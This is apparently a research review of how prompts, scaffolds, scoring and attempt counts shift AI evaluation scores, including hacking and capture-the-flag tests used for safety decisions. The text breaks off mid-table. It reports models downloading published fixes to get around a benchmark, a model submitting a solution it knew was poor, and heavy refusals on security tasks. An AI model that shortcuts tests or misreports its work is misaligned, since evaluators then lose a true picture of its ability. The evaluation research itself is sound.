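When an AI judge marked repeatedly with identical instructions, agreement was 0.89. When the instructions were reworded, agreement fell to an average of 0.47 for judging whether an answer was correct and 0.28 for rating open-ended replies out of ten. Agreement was 0.80 for people given the reworded instructions. The rewording sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher.

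This limits the remedy that Hua and colleagues propose, but probably only slightly for questions with a definite answer. Their judge only had to decide whether a reply matched a known answer, and one judge that Subasic and colleagues tested reached 0.85 on correctness. A biology test in which a model writes a long experimental plan is closer to the open-ended ratings. Subasic and colleagues found that combining marks from several versions of the instructions made the results much more stable.

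### Stronger models react less to wording

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test under three very different prompts. One contained only the question, one assigned an expert role and a method for eliminating answers, and one asked for only a single letter. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either, although earlier studies had found that option order caused large score swings in older models.

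A helpful prompt could not have raised a score of 98% by much, but the two smallest models had room to improve. One of them scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. The differences were not significant, though Ku could not rule out a real effect of two points.

Switching off the models' reasoning had a larger effect, lowering the strongest models' accuracy by up to 8 points. Yet when Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) read articles on reasoning models in full for *Frontier Lag*, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

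### Multiple choice and free answers

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question changes it far more than rewording it does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Subject of the questions | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI systems | 77.0% | 76.0% |
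| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |

Software marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the free ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and marking.

The general knowledge questions are the closest to a test of ability, and free answers lowered the score by 9.2 points. Guessing could explain about half of that. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score is

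k + (1 − k)/4

A model that scores 85.4% then knows the answers to about 80.5% of the questions. Faulty conversion of the questions explains some of the remaining gap. Three of the 50 questions still referred to options that the model could no longer see. When Gringras removed those questions, the gap for questions put directly to the models shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Gaps can be much larger. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, models that scored above 94% on multiple choice sometimes scored below 25% when they had to complete a text, and below 10% when they had to find errors in one. Finding an error is a different task from picking an answer, so format alone doesn't explain these gaps.

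A would-be attacker doesn't have four answers to choose from, so a free-answer test is closer to real misuse, and a high multiple-choice score may overstate the danger. But a low multiple-choice score is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, as long as the marking works.

### A scaffold that dropped the options

Gringras's main experiment tested whether safety scores stay the same when a model works inside a scaffold. It measured safe behaviour, such as avoiding bias and not flattering the user, and did not test dangerous ability. Six models answered the same questions in four setups, for 62,808 runs, of which Gringras analysed 60,112 after exclusions:

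- the question put directly to the model
- a loop in which the model could reason and use a few simple tools
- a second copy of the model that criticised the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate copy of the model, and combines the replies

The share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with the loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. On these figures alone, map-reduce seems to make models less safe.

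Gringras then checked what the copies had received. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it almost never passed on the answer options. Only eight of the 423 sub-questions Gringras inspected contained any sign of them, compared with half of the original inputs. The copies were answering open questions, and the last step had to turn their replies into a letter choice.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and reran 200 of the questions on five models. Together, the models had given 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly and 681 under map-reduce. With the options restored, they gave 784, recovering about 60% of the loss. The recovery was 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new sub-questions also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery.

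The scoring method also affected the results. Gringras compared a judge model with software that detects refusals by keywords, and found that the keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Switching methods turned an apparent 14-point drop for DeepSeek's model into a rise of nearly 4 points. Gringras also traced a 48-point gap on the AI facts to a bug in the scoring software.

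An ability test could go wrong in the same way. If a scaffold omits a detail when it passes a hacking task to a subagent, the resulting failure will look like a lack of skill. The next section compares scaffolds on ability directly.

### Right every time, or most of the time

Even when the prompt and marking are fixed, testers must decide how often a model has to answer a question correctly to pass it. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA questions 100 times. It answered roughly 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 trials, 36% in at least 90, and 47% in more than half.

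They point out that 30% is not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison is too harsh on the model, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. Even a model with a 99% chance of answering correctly each time would get all 100 right only 37% of the time.

The measured effect of the prompt also depended on the scoring standard. When Meincke and colleagues removed a sentence telling the model how to format its answer, GPT-4o's score fell by 8.6 points under the strictest standard, which was highly significant. It fell by 5.6 points under the nine-in-ten standard, just short of significance, and by 1.5 points under the majority standard, which could easily be chance. The sentence seems to have made the answers more consistent, or easier for software to read, without making the model more knowledgeable. As with pass@k,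 the right standard depends on how serious a failed attempt would be for the attacker.

They also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's average barely changed, but on individual questions the polite version scored up to 61 percentage points higher or 63 lower. With 100 trials per prompt, the standard deviation of such a difference from chance alone is at most about 7 points, so these swings are far too large to be chance. They cancelled out over 198 questions, but would be much less likely to cancel out in a test with ten hacking tasks.

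### The best of twenty prompts

A tester who knows that wording matters may try many prompts and report the best score. Luck will usually inflate that score, as it probably did when Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven emotional sentences.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever prompt it gets. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

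or 5 percentage points. If the tester tries 20 prompts and their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That is 9.3 points, so the best prompt will appear to score about 59%.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average excess of the best, 100 tasks | Average excess of the best, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
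| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |

On ten tasks, the best of 20 prompts would solve nearly eight on average, though each prompt really solves five.

In practice the excess is usually smaller, because the tester runs every prompt on the same tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard under all of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 9.3 points to 6.6. Luck also widens the gap between the best and worst prompts, so it probably accounts for part of the median gap of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found, though not for a gap of 76 points.

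In Ku's results, one prompt raised a small model's score on one test by luck. On that law school test of 77 questions, the model scored 53.2% with the plain question and 70.1% when told to give only a letter, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% with the plain question and 62.7% with the letter-only instruction.

The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and score it on another, as AISI already does, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. If all 20 prompts are equally good, the winner's score will fall back to 50% on average, but if the winner is better than the others, it will keep the real part of its advantage. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend fresh questions for this reason.

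Scoring the winning prompt on fresh tasks corrects its score, but the tester may still have picked a weaker prompt. Suppose the model solves 60% of tasks with one of the 20 prompts and 50% with each of the other 19. With 100 tasks in the first round and independent errors, the better prompt will come first only a little more than half the time. When a weaker prompt wins, the second round accurately scores it at about 50%, and the tester underestimates the model by about ten percentage points. The tester can reduce that risk by putting several of the leading prompts through another round of selection before the final scoring.

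## How much does the scaffold around a model change its score?

When researchers in 2026 moved models between well-built scaffolds on coding tasks, scores usually changed by a few points, about as much as they change from repeating a test. Researchers also found gaps of ten to thirty points, mostly where one scaffold lacked a tool, cut the model's work short or didn't suit that model. A gap that large could hide a dangerous capability, and a tester who has tried only one scaffold can't know whether there is such a gap.

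### How three scaffolds work

A language model only writes text, so the scaffold has to carry out whatever the model asks for and show it the result. The simplest common design is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which is a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tools, and a record of everything so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and asks for an action, such as running a command.
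3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

In a planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without any tools. A second copy of the model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. This makes the model think about the whole task before the output of dozens of commands fills its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. But the planner hasn't seen the target system, and the executor may stick to a wrong plan.

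METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, built a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model, the adviser, suggests a strategy. Several other copies, the actors, each propose an action, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

Triframe needs many model calls per action, but they could help in a long task, where one bad command can ruin hours of work. Suppose 2% of a model's actions are ruinous and the task takes 100 actions. The chance of finishing without a ruinous action is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the raters catch half of the ruinous actions, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But the raters are copies of the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes the actors make.

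### Low and high elicitation in 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found such a large gap between scaffolds that they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% in their own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model.

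Their scaffold was a loop with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. It stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens and deleted the oldest messages when the context window was full. The best scaffolds gave the model more computation and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Those prompts contain their designers' knowledge of the benchmark, so some of the 29-point gap probably wouldn't carry over to other tasks.

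Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. The simple-scaffold forecast was much too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The survey also suggests that scaffolds now matter less on this benchmark. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Opus 4 and 4.5. Developers have since trained their models to work as agents, so newer models probably do on their own much of what older scaffolds had to prompt them to do.

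Researchers sometimes express the benefit of a scaffold as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. Let S(C) be the score that a model trained with compute C gets in a plain scaffold, and let T(C) be its score in a better one. The gain is the number g for which

S(g × C) = T(C)

For example, a model might score 20% in a plain loop and 35% in a better scaffold. If a model trained with ten times the compute scores 35% in the plain loop, the better scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

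According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as 10 to 100 times more pre-training compute would. The estimate for LATS, a scaffold that searches through several possible sequences of actions, was about 10 times. These estimates are dated because they describe models that had little training as agents. The measure also depends heavily on the test. Where extra training compute barely raises the score, even a tiny improvement from a scaffold is equivalent to a huge increase in compute.

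### Three designs on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared scaffold designs on newer models and published his predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each.

The three scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-executor design, and Planner-Actor-Rater. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back. Starace based this design loosely on Triframe, whose raters choose between possible actions instead of reviewing answers.

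| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater, Level 2 | Planner-executor, Level 2 | Largest gap, Level 2 | Largest gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 6 points |
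| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. That was true of the three Claude models on Level 1, but on Level 2 the strongest of them, Opus, had the largest gap in the experiment, at 28 points. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

Three problems make the 28 points hard to interpret. First, ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct measures the tools as well as the loop. The models made an average of 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt in ReAct and six to nine in the other scaffolds, and the browser may account for some of that difference.

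Starace also switched the models' reasoning off to save money. A planning step partly makes up for missing reasoning, so the step probably helped more than it would have with reasoning on. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a similar pattern with a small Qwen model on 45 hard coding tasks. Switching off its reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by two or three points in two more elaborate scaffolds. Eleven points is only five tasks, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

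Of the 6,255 planned runs, 314 failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. All of them were runs of Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, and the table leaves them out. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out may inflate the planning scaffolds' scores, because the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long record, and long runs are probably harder than average. The true gap may well lie between the two figures.

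The two planning scaffolds give the cleanest comparison because they had the same tools. On Level 2, their scores differ by 1 point for Opus, about 4 for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Among the Claude models, the weakest is by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as Starace had predicted. The contrary result depends on the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools.

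*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and found mixed evidence on the same question. When a score of 0.8 out of 1 counted as a pass, stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted, there was almost no relationship (+0.16). Neither study supports skipping elicitation for strong models.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

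Anthropic and OpenAI have put years of work into Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds they offer to programmers. METR mostly uses ReAct and Triframe, so critics suspected that its results understated the models' abilities. In February 2026, METR tested this by measuring time horizons in both kinds of scaffold. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

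Codex is a simple loop, like ReAct, but with a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start subagents to plan or search code. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list, and each developer has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing results and recalculates the time horizons for each one. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better, although the difference was not statistically significant.

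METR also looked for faults that might have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It then gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

The comparison can't rule out a moderate advantage for the commercial scaffolds. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit the Codex scaffold better. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still matter to a safety decision.

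People also normally use both products interactively, and some features designed for that worked poorly when no user was present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Swapping scaffolds and repeating runs

A model's score changes a little each time someone repeats a test, so a score gap between two scaffolds means little until the tester knows how large that variation is. Liu and Han measured both the gap and the variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and repeating many of the runs unchanged.

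Repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and swapping the scaffold changed the same share. Swapping the model changed 26%. Most changes cancelled out in the total score. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, solved between 36 and 38 of these tasks whichever scaffold it used. Four models also attempted about 445 easier tasks, where Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds.

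The exceptions were quite large and differed in direction. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than two points higher on the larger set.

Two other studies found similar ranges. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds for the same model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap.

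Small test sets can't reliably detect differences of this size. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point gap only about half the time. Dangerous capability tests can be even smaller, such as the ten hacking challenges that Irregular gave Astra. If two scaffolds get similar scores on ten tasks, a tester has learned almost nothing about whether one is better.

Scaffolds can differ more in cost than in score. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another scaffold, Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Goose's reported total works out at only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, but the scaffolds normally resend the instructions and the record so far with each turn, so its count probably leaves out most of that repeated text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the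 gap. Liu and Han priced each model's tokens from one price list and found that the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model. This matters for testing because a scaffold that uses more tokens per task will reach a token budget sooner.

The scaffold also affects how a model fails. In Vats and Golev's experiments, runs in Goose tended to stop when the model got stuck. Runs in OpenHands-SDK more often ended in a wrong submission or ran out of turns, and runs in OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was similar for both models, so a tester reading the transcripts may mistake an effect of the scaffold for a weakness in the model.

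### When the ranking of models changes

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public record of agents' scores and costs. It usually tests each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues analysed its data for 18 models and found that most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. In extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

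The benefit of a specialised scaffold often depended on the model. On GAIA, switching to the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On a benchmark of scientific programming, however, the specialised scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. Dan and colleagues found the reverse, with the scaffold explaining 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The two analyses measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price, so a scaffold that gets the same score for less money counts as better. They also compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Dan and colleagues compared three mature scaffolds that all suit the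 same kind of work.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well the ranking of models survives a change of scaffold. Their measure runs from 0, where two scaffolds give unrelated rankings, to 1, where they agree. With a very large number of tasks, it approaches

M / (M + F)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and F is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If F is three times as large as M, the result is 0.25. Across nine benchmarks on the leaderboard, their estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852. These are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. Adding tasks does little to help. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.1, because new tasks don't show how the models would do in other scaffolds.

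A stable ranking is not enough for a safety decision, because a scaffold that adds 15 points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but may raise one model above a capability threshold.

### Why the studies disagree

The measured effect of a scaffold depends above all on the baseline. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found no advantage for Claude Code with the same model, but it used a different baseline and different tasks. In one of the studies that Liu and Han review, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark's software and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point gap reflects the connection more than the agent design, as does the result for the scaffold described earlier that dropped the answer options.

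The gap also depends on how hard people have tried to find a good scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. They thought the gap on Cybench was smaller probably because far less effort had gone into improving scores there. A small gap between the best and worst known scaffolds may mean only that few people have looked for a better one.

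Tools can change what a task measures. In early runs where Liu and Han left internet access on, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub 71% of the time. A scaffold with web access would have made the models look much better at programming than one without it. Liu and Han discarded those runs because they wanted to measure programming skill. An evaluator testing whether an attacker could succeed might want to allow the same shortcut, since the attacker would have internet access too.

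A scaffold can also do so much of the task that the test measures very little about the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a setup in which the scaffold handles every critical step and the model only fills in templates. All the models then score about the same.

Time and token budgets affect comparisons between scaffolds because scaffolds use them at different rates. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, checked 81 runs that the time limit had cut off and found that 22 had already produced working code. The scoring rule determines whether those runs count as successes, and a slower scaffold will have more such runs.

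Different models do better in different scaffolds. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Training can also make a model more dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. A company that tests its model only in its own product's scaffold, or only in an outside evaluator's, could therefore miss ability that shows up in the other.

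The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task, which an average can hide. Arjmandi tested Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks, and it scored 48.8% with Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% with a neutral one. But Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points better on the 19 programming contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

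Scaffolding may also help more on very long projects than on the short tasks in most benchmarks. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) says the company's engineers raised Claude's performance well above baseline on frontend design and long coding projects. Hacking a well-protected system is closer to a long project than to fixing a single bug.

### Known mechanisms and habits

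Testers can check in the logs how some parts of a scaffold affect a model's score. For example, when a model's reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode runs on the larger set of tasks ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

Liu and Han then raised the limit on 73 tasks where this had happened, running each task twice under each limit. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). That is six or seven more tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the whole set, so the limit seems to explain only part of the 8 to 9 points that this model lost in OpenCode.

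Context management also affects scores, because a scaffold that never trims its record will eventually fill the context window. This happened to mini-SWE-agent in 11 of 45 runs with the same model. Most of these runs were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so the overflow had little effect on its score. Context management matters more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite an experiment with a 20,000-token window in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score.

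Checking and retrying should help when the model can recognise a bad result more easily than it can avoid one. In Starace's experiment, Level 2 runs that hit a tool error still ended with a correct answer 57% of the time in Planner-Actor-Rater, 51% in the planner-executor scaffold and 38% in ReAct. The rater may have caught some of the errors, but the planner-executor scaffold did nearly as well without one, and ReAct had different tools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of checking.

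Other parts of a scaffold may remain mainly out of habit. Developers add instructions, reminders and special tools when a model makes a mistake, and may never check whether later models still need them. Liu and Han cite a study of one scaffold in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases without a significant improvement in a fixed model's score. In their own tests with Claude Opus 5, neither removing Claude Code's file-editing tools nor going back to a release from a year earlier changed the result on the 45 hard tasks by more than one task. A test of that size could miss a small benefit, but it gives no reason to think that adding features to a scaffold brings out more of a strong model's ability.

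Role names in scaffolds resemble the persona prompts discussed earlier. Starace's planner prompt begins "You are the Advisor", and his rater prompt begins "You are an evaluator". He didn't test the same sequence of steps without the titles. Expert personas did little for accuracy in other experiments, so the benefit more likely comes from the separate planning step or the second look at the answer than from the role names.

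These parts are difficult to test one at a time because they depend on each other. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes twelve dimensions on which scaffolds differ and argues that researchers can't evaluate them in isolation. For instance, better code search tools matter a great deal if the model has to find the relevant file itself, but much less if the user points to it. A tester can still remove one part, rerun the test, and compare the change in score with the variation between ordinary reruns. A part that makes no difference for one model may still help another, so the tester needs to check the result again when the model changes.

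## How large have the gaps been in tests for dangerous capabilities?

The largest well-documented gaps come from hacking tests in 2024, where better setups raised the same model's score by 60 points or more. Most of the gain came from tools, repeated attempts and room to reason. Wording mattered a lot when the original prompt left out information the model needed, such as the goal of the task. But scores did not improve when government institutes added step-by-step instructions of the kind common in prompting folklore.

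### Changing one setting at a time

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by government AI institutes from several countries. For the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Their version of InterCode has 79 tasks from a competition for high school students, and Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks.

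In the standard setup, each model had ten attempts at each task, a command line, a Python tool and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of most changes.

| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect: Model E solved about 68% on InterCode and 11% on Cybench |
| Model | Model E did somewhat better than Model F |
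| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's InterCode score fell by 39% in relative terms, with little effect on Model F |
| Prompt, two variations | No significant effect |
| Removing the Python tool or the command-line tools | No significant effect |
| Token budget, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the highest temperature, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions as at the lowest, but solved fewer tasks. The report's closing summary attributes this decline to Model F, but the detailed results consistently attribute it to Model E.

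The prompt therefore ranked below the benchmark, the model and, for Model E, the temperature. One new prompt told the model to reason in a chain of thought, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. Neither raised the average score of either model on either benchmark. On InterCode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one prompt and 62.8% with the other, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%.

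Some of these drops may well be real. Each InterCode score comes from 790 attempts, so by chance alone the difference between two prompts would have a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, and a drop of more than five points is over twice that. The statistical model estimated a single prompt effect across both models and both benchmarks, which makes an effect that occurs only on InterCode harder to detect.

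With the standard prompt, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered that to between 30% and 33%, but Model F did not solve more tasks.

The two variations are a small sample of possible prompts, and both were about reasoning. A prompt with better information about the task might have helped more. In one InterCode task, for example, four of the ten attempts failed because the task text gave the name of the file to use as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py".

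The tool test was also mild. The institutes removed each model's direct access to a tool but left the underlying software on the machine. Both models found simple workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line, though they used many more tokens. With a smaller token budget, this extra token use might have caused failures.

The number of attempts probably mattered more than any prompt. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the InterCode tasks. If it solved those tasks half the time on average, counting a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeded would raise its score from about 56% to about 85%. The institutes reported the average success rate, but they suggest considering this kind of measure, called pass@k, in future exercises.

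These two models were weak by current standards. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran newer ones on a 39-task version of Cybench in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, solved 76.1% with a budget of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. A larger budget did not help Models E and F, but it raised this stronger model's score by about ten points. An evaluator who chose a token limit by testing an older model could therefore set it too low for a newer one.

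In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 9.4% was very misleading. The model refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11.

### Google's Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and concluded that models still needed to improve a lot. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, suspected that Meta's prompt was partly responsible for the low scores. It gave the model the source code of a flawed program and asked for a single input that would trigger the flaw, in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning.

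Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether its solution worked. They also reran Meta's original prompt with up to 20 attempts, which shows how much repetition achieves without tools. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

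| Setup | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt, better crash detection | not tested | 0.32 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42, with better crash detection |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Both kinds of test involve errors in how a program uses memory. On buffer overflow, most of the improvement clearly came from the Naptime scaffold, which added 69 points with a single attempt, while giving the original setup 20 attempts added 18. All the successes from repeating the original prompt were partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores from that approach to level off at around 0.50.

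On memory corruption, better crash detection alone doubled the score, because the original software had missed some crashes. Naptime added only four more points when the model had one attempt, but 34 when it had 20.

But some of these problems had an unintended solution much easier than the intended one. After Glazunov and Brand removed the easier solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, given 20 attempts with each. The gain from Naptime shrank from 34 points to 23.

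These gains can't be divided exactly between wording and tools, because Naptime replaced a prompt that ruled out reasoning and introduced the tools at the same time. Glazunov and Brand did test one change of wording separately. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests had never mentioned that the model needed to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Naptime with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

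That one sentence raised the score by 46 points. Unlike a tip or a threat, it told the model what the task was. GPT-4 Turbo had already reached a perfect score without it, presumably because it could work out the goal. Glazunov and Brand discovered the omission by reading records of the smaller models' attempts, which is a more dependable way to find a useful sentence than copying one from social media.

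### Palisade's agents on InterCode

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, achieved an even better-known jump. Its paper *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 95% on InterCode, where Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29%. That comparison exaggerates the elicitation gap, because DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0 and Palisade mainly used GPT-4o. The two teams also excluded slightly different sets of tasks.

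Turtayev and colleagues' own runs allow a fairer comparison. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. Their final agent solved 81 in five attempts, with a stronger model, o1-preview, writing the plans. When GPT-4o wrote its own plans, the agent solved 79. Nine extra attempts with the basic scaffold therefore added 17 tasks, and the new setup added another 36 with five attempts instead of ten.

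The new agent wrote down its reasoning before each action, as in the ReAct loop described earlier, and stopped to plan. It could see its whole history instead of only the last five actions, and much more of each command's output. It also had extra software, more turns and a stricter format for its commands. Turtayev and colleagues changed these features one at a time to see which mattered.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved out of 85 |
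|---|---|
| None | 81 |
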